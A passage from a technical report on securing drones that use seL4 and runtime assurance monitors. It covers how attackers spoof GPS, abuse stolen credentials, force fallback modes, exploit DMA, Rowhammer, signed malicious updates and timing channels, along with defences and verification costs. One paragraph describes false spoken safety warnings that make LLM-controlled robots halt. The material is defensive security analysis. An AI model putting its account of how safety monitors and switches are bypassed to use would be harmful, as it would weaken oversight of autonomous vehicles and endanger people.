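*Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) simulated a drone that stopped using GPS after detecting spoofing. Its position estimate then drifted, so it had only a limited time to get out of the spoofer's range. For a geofenced drone, the recovery manoeuvre has to finish before the drift uses up E.

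### Stolen credentials and harmful commands

The HACMS team assumed that an authorised user may give any command, and that attackers can always jam the radio because nobody can keep them off the spectrum.

Under the first assumption, security means checking that a command is well formed and comes from an authorised user. An attacker who steals a ground station's keys can send commands that pass both checks. Cofer and colleagues concede that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" if an attacker takes over an authorised identity.

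The geofence limits such a thief only if the stolen keys don't let the thief move it. If the ground station can redraw the boundary in flight, release the recovery controller or update the monitor, the thief can too. Loading the boundary before take-off, as Safeguard does, prevents the first of these attacks, but it also prevents a legitimate operator from changing the boundary in an emergency.

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, study an attacker who has taken over both the ground station and the drone's network software. The attacker sends only commands that the drone's protocol allows. The protocol is MAVLink, which many civilian drones use and which has more than 300 commands. The paper examines three kinds of attack:

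- **Bounds that are too loose.** The PX4 autopilot lets a ground station change about 200 settings in flight, and each has an allowed range. Some combinations leave the drone unstable even though every setting is within its range.
- **Conditions that nobody enforces.** The manual for ArduPilot, another autopilot, says the parachute should open only when the drone is not climbing. Earlier researchers opened it during a climb because the software did not check.
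- **Leftover data.** In one reported incident, with no attacker involved, waypoints from a failed upload stayed in memory and the drone later followed them instead of its new mission. An attacker could plant old waypoints deliberately, and since missions can include geofences, they could alter the fence as well.

The proposed defence combines partitions with a command checker called DATUM. The drone's network software and flight software run in separate Linux virtual machines on seL4 and share only a block of memory for messages. DATUM applies written rules to each message before the flight software receives it. seL4 prevents the network software from bypassing DATUM, which blocks harmful commands that seL4 would let through. As with the planner's shared page of routes, the protected side has to copy each message before checking it.

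DATUM detected all three attacks, which shows that the mechanism works. But the team had written its rules with those attacks in mind, so the result is little evidence that it would detect an attack nobody has thought of. The tests ran entirely in simulation. On PX4, the average message delay rose from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds, and a drone flying at 8 metres per second would travel about 5 centimetres in the added time. On ArduPilot, the delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds. The flight software still depended on a Linux kernel inside its own partition.

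The rules can also be wrong. The paper's example of a rule for the loose bounds calculates the highest safe turning rate by multiplying three control settings. One of them is zero by default, which would make the limit zero. The limit also rises with the settings, although the crash that motivated the rule happened when two of them were high. The formula is only an illustration, but a real rule could easily contain a similar mistake.

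A runtime assurance system's safety argument covers commands that affect only the untrusted controller. The dangerous commands change parts of the trusted side, such as the recovery controller's settings, the boundary or the parachute release. Removing such a command from the trusted side's interface protects that side better than checking the command, because a checking rule can be wrong.

### Forcing the fallback

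An attacker can cut off an authorised operator by jamming the link or by flooding the receiver with messages, even if the drone rejects every one. The HACMS team could still require that, if the link failed, the drone carry out a "no-communication behaviour" that engineers had chosen in advance.

*Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) reports that the Crazyflie, a tiny research drone, crashed in autonomous flight when attackers jammed its link, and attributes the crash to the lack of a safe mode.

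An attacker can use a drone's safe mode to choose what the drone does. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) points out that if a drone is programmed to hover and then land when it loses its link, someone who jams the link can take its payload or the drone itself. Programming it to return home instead is no better if the attacker can also spoof GPS. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran captured a CIA drone in 2011 by jamming its link and then feeding it false coordinates. Shepard and colleagues call the claims "highly questionable", partly because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals.

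The consequences can be worse for a military aircraft. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) warns that jamming can hold an aircraft in a hover, making it easier to shoot down, and that false sensor data could trigger a self-destruct mechanism meant for use if the aircraft is captured.

An attacker can trigger a drone's geofence by spoofing its position. C4ADS's *Above Us Only Stars* (2019) investigated nearly 10,000 suspected cases of spoofing in Russia, Syria and elsewhere. According to C4ISRNET's *Did Russia spoof coastal GPS to protect Putin from drones* (2019), the false coordinates were all at airports. Most commercial drones have built-in rules against flying near airports, so a false airport position activates those rules. The idea that the spoofing was meant to stop drones is an inference from this pattern.

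Attackers can also raise a false alarm with data other than position. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how robots controlled by language models halt when they hear a short, false safety warning. Filtering out words such as "stop" would also keep the robots from obeying real warnings.

A better monitor cannot fully solve this problem. Al-Eryani simulated one attack against several monitors, in which falsified measurements fitted both a safe and an unsafe state. A monitor that acted on the state the attacker preferred never handed over control, and the system reached 53 times its safety limit. A monitor that acted on the worst state consistent with the measurements kept the system at 58% of the limit, but the attacker still forced a handover at step 13 of the simulation. Handing over as soon as the measurements were ambiguous also kept the system safe,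 but let the attacker end the mission at step 5.

A latched system, which does not automatically return control after switching to the recovery controller, may end its mission after one false alarm, while an unlatched one lets the attacker switch it back and forth. If capture counts as a failure, designers should leave hostile territory out of the safe set S and choose a recovery manoeuvre that avoids it. An attacker gains less from forcing a handover if the drone can do something other than land, such as climb away on inertial navigation.

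### Mistakes in the specification

A monitor can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be wrong, most simply because it was given a wrong boundary. Young and colleagues identify the boundary polygons as the input most vulnerable to errors, and they follow aviation standards that require evidence of the data's accuracy, origin and timeliness. Their formal verification found awkward shapes that the algorithms had to handle, but it could not detect that a surveyor had put a building's corner in the wrong place or that a no-fly zone had moved since the last update.

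A recovery action can be safe at one height and dangerous at another. A drone that cuts its power keeps moving forwards as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, it travels this far from height h:

v√(2h/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 8 metres per second, the distance is about 20 metres from a height of 30 metres and about 40 metres from a height of 120 metres. A terminate line that suits low flight is too close to the boundary for high flight, and a false height reading can put the line in the wrong place. A parachute needs enough height to open, and ArduPilot's documentation sets a minimum altitude, so a monitor that relies on a parachute needs a different recovery near the ground.

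Designers can also overlook a state the vehicle can reach. Two Amazon delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other in late 2024, after cutting power to their propellers at 217 and 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), US accident investigators found that faulty lidar (laser range-finder) readings had made the software register a landing. A software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

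Turning the propellers off is correct for a drone on the ground, much as low control gains are correct for the Little Bird on its skids. An earlier model of the drone had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground. Amazon disputes that these switches would have prevented the crashes, as Futurism's *Droning On* reports. Still, a rule that required two different kinds of sensor to agree before cutting power would have prevented a single faulty reading from turning the propellers off.

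Switching to the recovery controller may not help if it uses the same bad data as the monitor. In emulated attacks on a drone's sensors, *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) found that the failsafe quickly detected one kind of false data, but the drone crashed anyway. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that the safety case for a Simplex system must analyse shared sensors and show that the fallback can keep the vehicle in the safe set.

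### Defences and the gaps they leave

A parser is code that turns incoming bytes into data a program can use. DARPA attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers, and HACMS researchers used formal verification to prove parsers correct for every possible input. A verified parser keeps a malformed message from corrupting the monitor, but it still accepts a correctly formatted message that contains false data.

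Input validation goes further by rejecting messages whose contents are implausible, stale or out of sequence. The filters that CASE's tools insert automatically can do some of this. Validation still accepts false values that are plausible, such as a position 10 metres from the true one.

Signal authentication and better antennas make counterfeit satellite signals harder to use. Europe's Galileo system can authenticate its navigation messages, but *MIXED-SENSE* (2024) cites demonstrations in which attackers succeeded by recording and rebroadcasting genuine signals. Newer Ukrainian drones carry antennas that filter out spoofed signals, and use cameras and inertial sensors as a backup. However, cameras need visibility and recognisable ground, and inertial sensors drift.

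Diverse sensors protect a monitor best when those the attacker cannot influence are enough to determine the system's state by themselves. In Al-Eryani's mobile-phone network, six measurement channels came from handsets, which an attacker might control. With two trusted counters inside the base station, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel. With three, it could tolerate all six being corrupt, because the trusted counters determined the state by themselves. A drone's accelerometers and gyroscopes are hard to influence by radio, but they cannot determine its position without a starting point. The drone therefore needs at least one trusted source of absolute position before its trusted sensors can determine its state.

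Where no such source exists, the monitor can act on the worst position that the measurements allow instead of the estimated one. This shrinks the usable area. In a square area 200 metres wide, a drone that triggers the monitor 30 metres from the boundary can use 49% of the area at full speed. If the possible position error grows from 10 to 25 metres, the trigger distance becomes 45 metres and the usable area falls to 30%. If the uncertainty keeps growing, the monitor eventually triggers everywhere in the area, and the recovery controller stays in charge.

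## What can an attacker do beneath the proofs?

An attacker who cannot get around the kernel's rules may try to break the computer that enforces them. seL4's theorems describe a mathematical model of a processor, which simplifies or omits the radios, cameras and memory chips connected to the real processor that runs the monitor and switch. The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of conditions the real computer must meet for the theorems to apply. For a runtime assurance system, the main question about each condition is whether its failure would let an attacker alter the switch or only learn a secret.

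| Assumption | Size | What could happen if it is false | Threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm | A program keeps the kernel's privilege after a system call | Integrity and secrecy |
| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines | The kernel starts in a state that the proofs do not cover | Integrity and secrecy |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Part of the assembly code | A program keeps access to memory that the kernel has taken away | Integrity and secrecy |
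| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | The processor and its memory | Data changes without any program writing to it | Integrity and secrecy |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved | Every such device and its driver | A device overwrites the kernel or the switch | Integrity and secrecy |
| The model includes every channel that carries information | No fixed size, and known to be false | One program works out another's secrets from timing | Secrecy only |

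The assembly code mostly handles entering and leaving the kernel. A mistake there could leave the processor in privileged mode when it returns to the untrusted controller, which could then rewrite anything.

Address translation is easy to get wrong because the processor keeps recent entries from the kernel's memory tables in a small, fast store. When the kernel takes a page of memory from the controller and gives it to the monitor, it must also clear the old entry from that store. Otherwise, the controller can keep writing to the monitor's page even though the tables no longer allow it.

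The boot code runs before any untrusted program, so an attacker has few ways to exploit a flaw in it during normal operation. Replacing the boot code is a more promising attack. The seL4 team proved an earlier version of it correct against a detailed specification, but the current proofs begin after the boot code finishes.

One part of the proof also rests on a manual argument. The kernel reaches its own memory through translation tables that it manages, so a mistake in them could change what the kernel reads. The team identified the conditions that prevent this and proved that the kernel meets them. But no machine checked that the conditions were complete, and the Foundation acknowledges the potential for human error.

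On some architectures, a device driver that writes to a read-only hardware register may halt the whole system. The Foundation therefore requires designers to verify such drivers or put a verified component in front of them. On a vehicle, a halted kernel stops the monitor, switch and recovery controller together.

### Devices that write directly to memory

Having a program copy every byte of every camera image would waste processor time, so the driver gives the camera the address of a buffer, and the camera writes the image there itself. This is called direct memory access (DMA). Radios, storage drives and the accelerators that run neural networks use it too.

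QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices*, documentation for a commercial microkernel system, explains that the processor's memory protection does not apply to writes by direct memory access (DMA) devices, so controlling those writes requires separate hardware.

Suppose the camera driver on the example drone has capabilities only to the camera's control registers and its own memory. An attacker who takes over the driver can make the camera store its next image at the address of the switch's code, overwriting the switch. The kernel does not prevent this, because the driver has the right to write to the camera's registers. According to seL4's FAQ, a DMA device can in theory overwrite any memory on the machine, including the kernel. W(camera) in the drone's policy therefore grows from {camera, planner} to every component, even though no capability has changed.

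The attacker may also control the device itself. Many radios and storage drives have their own processors and firmware, and malicious firmware can ignore the address that an uncompromised driver supplies.

An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) closes this route. It sits between the devices and memory and holds a table for each device, much like the tables the processor uses for programs. The kernel lists the camera's buffer in the camera's table, and the IOMMU blocks the camera's writes to any other address. The *I/OMMU module* from certMILS, a European project on certifying partitioned systems, treats devices as a threat to the secrecy and integrity of memory.

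seL4's proofs leave out the kernel's management of an IOMMU, and the unproved support has practical limits. The seL4 project's list of known caveats says that the developers tested Intel's version, VT-d, on only two chipsets. On others, the kernel might hang at startup, behave strangely, or report a problem and disable the IOMMU. An engineer who missed that report could fly a vehicle that seemed normal but had no protection from its devices.

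Interrupts are a related gap on Intel machines. Modern devices raise an interrupt by sending a short message, and according to the caveats list, seL4 did not yet use the IOMMU to check those messages. An untrusted virtual machine that controlled such a device could therefore make it send any interrupt with any content. The developers concluded that designers could not securely give such a device to an untrusted virtual machine.

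A designer can avoid much of the problem by keeping DMA away from the trusted side. Position sensors and motor controllers often use slow serial links, and a driver can copy that data with the processor. Where a device needs DMA, a small trusted component can check each request before the device receives it. If the device's buffer starts at address b and has length L, the component accepts a request to write n bytes at address a only if:

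b ≤ a and a + n ≤ b + L

The sum a + n must not overflow, because a very large n could wrap it around to a small number that passes the test. This check stops a hostile driver, but stopping a hostile device requires an IOMMU or a separate computer.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* argues that attackers who took over the network component on the Little Bird's mission computer could only inject or modify packets, which encryption makes harmless. That argument also depends on the DMA assumption. If the network hardware can write anywhere in memory, attackers who control the component could do much worse than tamper with packets.

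### Memory faults and physical access

Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge that slowly leaks, so the memory chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading one row very often between refreshes can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. An ordinary program may be able to cause it by reading only its own memory.

If a monitor stores an altitude limit of 120 metres as a whole number, flipping the bit worth 1,024 raises the limit to 1,144 metres. A single flipped bit in the kernel's memory tables could give the controller access to a memory page that belongs to the switch.

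Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that formal models implicitly assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer violates this assumption, so a theorem about such a model remains valid but does not describe a machine vulnerable to the attack.

seL4 has no specific defence against Rowhammer, but designers can choose which physical memory each component uses. They can leave unused rows between the controller's memory and the monitor's, provided that they know how the chip arranges its rows, which manufacturers often do not publish.

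Error-correcting memory commonly adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit block of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips in the same block can look like one repairable flip, and the memory then changes a fourth bit and passes on wrong data. Many computers stop or restart when they detect an error they cannot repair, so an attacker who can flip two bits in a block might use this to stop the monitor. The vehicle therefore needs a safe response to the restart.

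Fault injection means deliberately disturbing the hardware, for example with a dip in the supply voltage, an irregular clock signal or an electromagnetic pulse. This can make the processor skip an instruction, such as the one that acts on the monitor's decision. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave by irradiating it, overclocking it or overusing its memory. Most of these attacks require equipment close to the chip, but many chips let software change the clock speed and voltage, so only a trusted program may hold the capability to those controls.

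HACMS excluded attackers with physical access, and no kernel can protect a vehicle from someone who has captured it. That person can read its storage, replace its chips and connect to its debugging ports. The designer can still protect the rest of the fleet by giving each vehicle its own keys, so that keys taken from one do not work on the others. Maintenance can give an attacker brief physical access, which was all the USB attack on the Little Bird needed. The partitions contained that attack because it entered through an untrusted partition.

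### Secure boot and attestation

Someone with access to a vehicle's storage can replace the kernel before it starts, and the proofs don't apply to the replacement. Secure boot is the usual defence. The chip contains a small program that nobody can rewrite and a public key or a fingerprint of one. At power-on, that program checks a digital signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next until the whole system is running.

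Secure boot protects the 1,200 lines of boot code from alteration but does not show that they are correct. It also acts only at startup, so it cannot detect a bit that flips in flight. An attacker who corrupts the stored software can still keep the vehicle from starting unless it has a second copy that no running program can change.

Attestation, which the CASE team used to let a drone check its ground station, can also let the station check the drone. As each piece of software sᵢ loads, the vehicle combines it with the previous measurement mᵢ₋₁, using a cryptographic hash function H:

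mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ sᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. In practice, changing any piece changes the final value. The vehicle signs that value together with a fresh random number from the ground station. The station compares the signed value with the one it expects before authorising take-off.

### A malicious update with a valid signature

A signature identifies who approved a piece of software but does not show what the software does. An attacker who steals the signing key, breaks into the computer that builds the software, or bribes an engineer can produce a malicious software image that passes secure boot. If the operator records that image as the expected one, it passes attestation too.

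An attacker can leave the proved seL4 binary unchanged and add one entry to the image's capability list that gives the planner access to the motors. The kernel then enforces the attacker's policy exactly. Checking only the kernel would miss this, so attestation also has to cover the capability list, the monitor's code and its safety limits.

A legitimate update can also leave a vehicle running a kernel that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 project warns that changing configuration settings generally breaks the proofs, apart from a few settings such as the domain schedule. If an engineer turns on a second processor core to give the neural network more computing power, the vehicle will run an unproven kernel with a valid signature. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* warns seL4 users that downloading the kernel does not mean they have a verified one.

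Several measures make a bad update harder:

- Two teams can build the image independently from the published source code and sign it only if their results match byte for byte. This protects against one compromised build computer, but not against malicious source code.
- The release process can rerun the proofs and the check on the binary for the exact configuration in the image.
- A counter that only increases can stop the vehicle from accepting an old signed version with a known flaw.
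- The trusted side can have its own signing key, so frequent updates to the neural network do not require anyone to use the key that can replace the monitor.

The program that writes updates to storage belongs in the trusted computing base if the vehicle starts whatever is stored there without checking it. The integrity theorem covers the copy of the monitor in memory, but a hostile program with access to the storage drive could replace the copy that will run after the next restart.

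### How a leaked key becomes a control failure

A leaked secret rarely helps an attacker against a runtime assurance system. The exception is a key that authorises commands to the trusted side.

Suppose a drone and its ground station share one secret key, and the drone obeys any message protected with that key, including an order to release the recovery controller. An attacker in the camera's partition learns the key and sends it over Wi-Fi to an accomplice, who sends the drone a release order from within radio range. The cryptographic component accepts the order, the switch returns control to the planner, and the planner, which the attacker also controls, flies the drone out of its area. Every component does only what the policy allows, and the integrity theorem holds throughout.

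The leak can be slow. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes.

The best protection is to store no key on the drone that can sign orders. With public-key signatures, the ground station signs its orders with a private key, and the drone stores only the public key that checks them. An attacker who reads all of the drone's memory still cannot forge an order. Someone could still steal the private key on the ground, so the monitor must apply its full test before it releases control.

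### Timing channels and time protection

The attackers in the HACMS quadcopter demonstration failed to find the radio keys in memory, but a timing attack does not need to read them. It works because programs sharing a cache affect each other's speed. In prime and probe, a spy program fills the cache with its own data, waits while another program runs, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read shows that the other program used that part of the cache. If a cryptographic program looks up different addresses for different keys, the slow reads reveal information about the key.

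Cryptographers try to stop secrets leaking through timing by writing code whose timing does not depend on them. *Granite* (2026) describes how attacks since Spectre and Meltdown have invalidated the assumptions behind that method. seL4 has optional defences against Meltdown and Spectre-style attacks, but the project lists two newer attacks on x86 processors, Zenbleed and Inception, for which it has no specific defence.

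Time protection is a more general solution. *Time Protection* (2018) describes an experimental version of seL4 that divides or resets every piece of hardware state that two domains share. It uses three mechanisms:

- **Dividing the large caches.** The location of data in memory determines which part of a large cache can hold it. The kernel sorts memory pages into groups called colours and gives each domain different colours, so their data never competes for the same space.
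- **Clearing the small caches.** Each core's own caches and branch predictors are too small to divide, so the kernel resets them whenever it changes domain.
- **Padding.** Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data. The kernel therefore waits until the longest possible time has passed, so that the delay reveals nothing.

The number of colours is the cache size divided by the page size and by the number of "ways", the places where each item can go. A one-megabyte cache with 16 ways and four-kilobyte pages has 16 colours. Designers of a runtime assurance system must also add the padded switching time to δ if a switch can occur between a dangerous command and the handover.

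The design closed every channel the team studied, with small or negligible overhead, except where the processor prevented it. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors in those tests had no instruction to clear some of their internal state. On some of them, software also could not turn off the feature responsible, which left channels that no kernel could close.

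Researchers at ETH Zurich added the missing instruction, fence.t, to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction resets all the hidden state in a core and pads the delay. It closed all known timing channels on that processor, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023). It took 0.4% more silicon and added no delay beyond the time needed to clear the core's data cache.

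Nobody has yet proved that seL4 enforces time protection. An exact proof would require the full sequence of memory accesses, which processor specifications do not give. Buckley and colleagues instead track the set of addresses that a domain might touch, including any the kernel accesses for it. If this set stays within the domain's own share of memory and the hardware meets a written contract, no sequence of these accesses can leak information to another domain.

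Adding the set to seL4's existing proofs was difficult. Sison (2026), in the September talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that the set changed at more than 125 points in the kernel's specification, while many older proofs relied on nothing changing. At least 685 breakages remained after the team had fixed others. The team now uses a fixed set and is still proving, for the abstract specification, that the kernel's references never point outside it. For the C code, Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel.

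The proofs in progress assume a single core and complete isolation between domains, but an untrusted controller has to send commands to the monitor. Even a one-way channel can leak information back to the sender, because the receiver's reads from shared memory can push the sender's data out of the cache, causing a delay that the sender can measure.

Sison reports measurements of several solutions on seL4. Copying data between separate buffers removed the leak but added about 19% to 34% overhead per page. Reserving colours for the shared memory wasted cache space. Loading other data into the shared part of the cache to clear it did not stop the leak when the buffer was large. The team is now using a RISC-V system whose cache can be divided flexibly and cleared one part at a time.

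Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* says that the German company PlanV will verify the implementation of fence.t, which would support the hardware side of the contract. Until proofs and suitable chips are available, designers using Arm or x86 can put command keys in a separate security chip or keep them off the vehicle.

### Are the proofs brittle?

Murray and van Oorschot call proofs an "especially brittle" form of assurance. Murray was the first author of the paper that proved seL4's confidentiality. A theorem holds only if all its assumptions do, which they consider naive to expect of a large deployed system. They ask whether a proof's value disappears when one assumption fails, and know of no way to measure what remains.

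Their example is the confidentiality theorem, which at the time required the system to turn off device interrupts, so drivers had to keep checking their devices instead. The theorem didn't cover a system that used interrupts, even if its designer only cared whether one partition could read another's memory. A weaker theorem that allowed interrupts might be true, but nobody had proved one. Few people are equipped to notice such a mismatch. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it.

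The standard reply is that the list of assumptions shows engineers where to concentrate. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, wrote in 2009, "To attack any of these properties, this is where you would have to look." Because of the proof, engineers no longer had to search 7,500 lines of C. *Introducing Device Untyped Memory in seL4*, from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where the team then worked, describes a repair that the list led to. The trusted program that sets up devices could label a device's registers as ordinary memory, which could crash the kernel. This violated a stated assumption, and the team changed the kernel and extended the proofs to rule it out.

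When the seL4 team finished the confidentiality proof, they warned that it might miss a processor register that the kernel never used and failed to clear. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a channel of almost exactly this kind on the processor for which they had verified seL4. One program could have used it to send signals to another program it was not supposed to contact. The team then used a detailed model of the Arm instruction set to search for similar gaps.

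A published list also covers only the assumptions behind the kernel's own proofs. Sison describes a gap between those proofs and a proof about a monitor running on the kernel. Proving a monitor correct requires knowing, for instance, that a call to wait for a message returns with the right message and leaves the monitor's other data unchanged. seL4's manual describes this behaviour, but the existing proofs do not establish it in a form that a proof about the monitor could use. In July 2026, Sison's team had almost completed proofs in that form for a few cases.

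The reply is convincing for attacks on the switch, because the relevant assumptions are few and engineers can check most of them on a particular vehicle. A failure of secrecy does not undo the integrity theorem, and a faulty driver does not bring back buffer overflows in the kernel's C code. The criticism is strongest after deployment, when a new camera, processor or setting can make an assumption false without causing a visible fault. The HACMS rule counted memory as protected whenever a model listed seL4 as the operating system, so it could not detect such a change. A better rule would also require a proved configuration and a confined set of DMA devices, and engineers would recheck it before signing each update.

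## What does this protection cost, and who uses it now?

The seL4 team kept count of its work, so the price of a proved kernel is unusually well documented. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, reported it in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
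| Specifications and proof of functional correctness | 11.5 |
| Proof of the fast path | 0.4 |
| Proofs of integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality, including changes to the specification | 3.4 |
| Check of the compiled binary | 2 |
| capDL model of the kernel and its proof | 2 |

The total effort was about 31 person-years, and writing the kernel took only 7% of it. The team counted some of these hours week by week and estimated others conservatively.

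Most of the effort went into proving functional correctness. The refinement between the abstract and executable specifications took eight person-years, and 80% of that went into establishing invariants. Integrity, the theorem that runtime assurance depends on most, was one of the least laborious to prove. It took about seven person-months because, once functional correctness was proved, the team could work from the short abstract specification. The team estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long.

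Trustworthy Systems puts the proofs at 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. That is roughly 23 lines of proof for every line of C. The team expected that building a similar kernel again would take much less work, about eight person-years including the proof of functional correctness, because the tools already existed.

### Keeping the proofs current

When someone changes the kernel, the proofs that depend on the changed part stop working until someone repairs them. An automated system rechecks all the proofs after every change and identifies the broken ones. The cost of the repair depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it disturbs:

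| Change to the kernel | Effort to repair or extend the proofs |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, one day to write | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones, one day to write | Less than 0.25 person-months |
| Redesign of the scheduler to shorten the longest delays | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities, less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, Arm memory tables and address spaces, several person-months to write | 1.5–2 person-years |

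A reply capability lets a program answer a caller once and then disappears. It was a small addition, but it made the kernel create and delete capabilities while sending a message, which broke assumptions throughout the proofs. Some conditions the team then needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and re-prove them for the whole kernel.

The scheduler example matters for a safety monitor because the monitor's reaction delay includes the kernel's longest delays. A vehicle maker who uses a proved configuration unchanged avoids this proof work, but one who modifies the kernel to save a few microseconds may need proof engineers for most of a year. However, according to the 2014 paper, a verified kernel does not need fixes for implementation bugs, which are usually a frequent kind of change.

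### Is it cheaper than testing?

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* ends with the claim that developers can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 "for a cost that is lower than traditional testing". Whether this is true depends on what the testing has to achieve.

The published figures support the claim that a formally verified kernel can cost less than conventional high-assurance software. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* puts the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code, and the cost of repeating the work at $127 per line. An industry rule of thumb for level 6 of the Common Criteria, one below the top, is $1,000 per line. Comparing a research group's costs with an industry estimate favours the research group, whose figures imply about $139,000 per person-year. But a contractor that charged twice as much would still cost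 less than $1,000 per line.

Compared with ordinary good engineering, verified software costs more, by the developers' own account. Their estimates vary:

- The 2014 paper puts a repeat of the project at twice the cost of a conventional system with no special assurance.
- *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude, says that Pistachio, an earlier unverified microkernel, cost two to three times less than seL4.
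- Klein and colleagues (2017) give a factor of about five over good embedded engineering.

Much of the variation probably comes from what each estimate counts. The kernel and all the correctness work took 22.7 person-years, which is 5.7 times the four that a standard cost model gives for a conventional kernel. The ratio falls to 2.3 if the nine person-years spent on reusable tools are left out and the comparison is with the six that the Pistachio kernel took. A figure of 25 times has also circulated, but a post on the seL4 mailing list rejects it and suggests that the article's author may have been misled by an early total of about 25 person-years.

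The claim about testing is more plausible for a whole vehicle than for a kernel, because partitions let a designer verify only a small part of the software. At $127 to $362 per line, a 1,000-line monitor would cost $127,000 to $362,000 to write and prove, while the 87,000 lines of the Little Bird's original mission application would cost $11 million to $32 million. A new project pays nothing for the kernel's own proof. The per-line estimates are rough, since control software full of fractional arithmetic may be harder to prove than a kernel.

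Still, the claim comes without a budget for converting the Little Bird or for testing an equivalent helicopter to the same standard. The conversion also did not replace testing, since Boeing still ran simulations and flew verification and practice flights before the final demonstration. Most of the new flight software was memory-safe Ivory code, which is much cheaper than fully proved code but gives a weaker guarantee. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the approach is cheaper than conventional high-assurance development, but not that it is generally cheaper than testing.

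### What slowed the engineers

Many of the practical problems in HACMS had little to do with proofs. Rockwell Collins reports that integration problems on the quadcopter, the worst of them with device drivers, took several person-months to fix. One binary crashed on startup because the build included two copies of the memory for communication between tasks, and the build tools gave no warning that the chip had run out of space.

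On the Little Bird, Boeing's engineers had four main complaints:

- **Build times.** Ivory's compile time grew far faster than the code. The problem first appeared when Boeing converted the flight computer, whose software contained large sections of code, and some recompilations took over ten minutes. CAmkES was also slow with components that reserved a lot of memory, because it declared every four-kilobyte block separately. Rebuilding the whole system could take more than 20 minutes.
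- **Tools that did not fit together.** Trusted Build needed the names of the functions where each component starts, but the Ivory compiler chose those names. Engineers had to design the system, write and compile the components, copy the names from the generated C, and then update the design.
- **Debugging.** A fault would show up in machine-generated C, and engineers had to trace it back to code in another language. Memory protection got in the way of looking inside a running component, and authentication made it difficult to restart part of the system.
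- **Old hardware.** Boeing had to replace the mission computer's processor, and the flight computer's PowerPC chip ruled out seL4 altogether.

Porting old code to Ivory was also awkward. Ivory's type system requires a separate index type for each array size, so developers copied and pasted definitions, which can introduce inconsistencies.

The quadcopter team also could not analyse whether every task would meet its deadline, because the design language could not express how one incoming message triggers one of several outgoing ones, and the available analysis tools were research prototypes or handled only simple schedules. The safety argument for a runtime assurance system with the same gap would rely on an untested value for the reaction delay δ.

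The project showed that engineers who were not proof specialists could do the work, though with a great deal of help from the researchers who built the tools. Some of the engineers came from Boeing's defence business rather than its research division.

### Where the technology went

According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, the agency has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. DARPA's account does not give the models or the number in service. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports a contract to apply the technology to US Navy programmes, after demonstrations on drones and a soldier's vision helmet.

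The abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2026), the annual meeting of seL4's developers and users, give more detail about current projects:

- The Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory have created a satellite software platform on seL4, with its own components written in Rust. The company DornerWorks is adding a virtual machine so that operators can move old flight software across one program at a time.
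- An Army ground-vehicle project has proofs of concept that run the Robot Operating System, widely used robotics software, on seL4.
- DornerWorks planned to demonstrate seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings.

PROVERS, which followed CASE, is DARPA's main successor to this line of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, it aims to give defence and aerospace engineers tools that fit into their normal development process and that they can use without being experts in formal methods. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads a team called INSPECTA. Like HACMS, PROVERS pairs an open platform with a restricted one. Hardin (2025), of Collins, identifies the restricted platform as the company's mission computer for "launched effects", small drones that soldiers or aircraft launch from tubes.

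That computer runs RapidEdge, a product the company tested for the Army, according to Defense Daily's *Collins Aerospace Successfully Tests New Mission System For Army's Air-Launched Effects*. Its software includes autonomous behaviours, an avoidance control component and a link to the vehicle's autopilot. Collins Aerospace (2025) says the team has completed an initial integration of seL4. Most deployed units use a 64-bit Arm chip, and seL4 has an integrity proof for that architecture.

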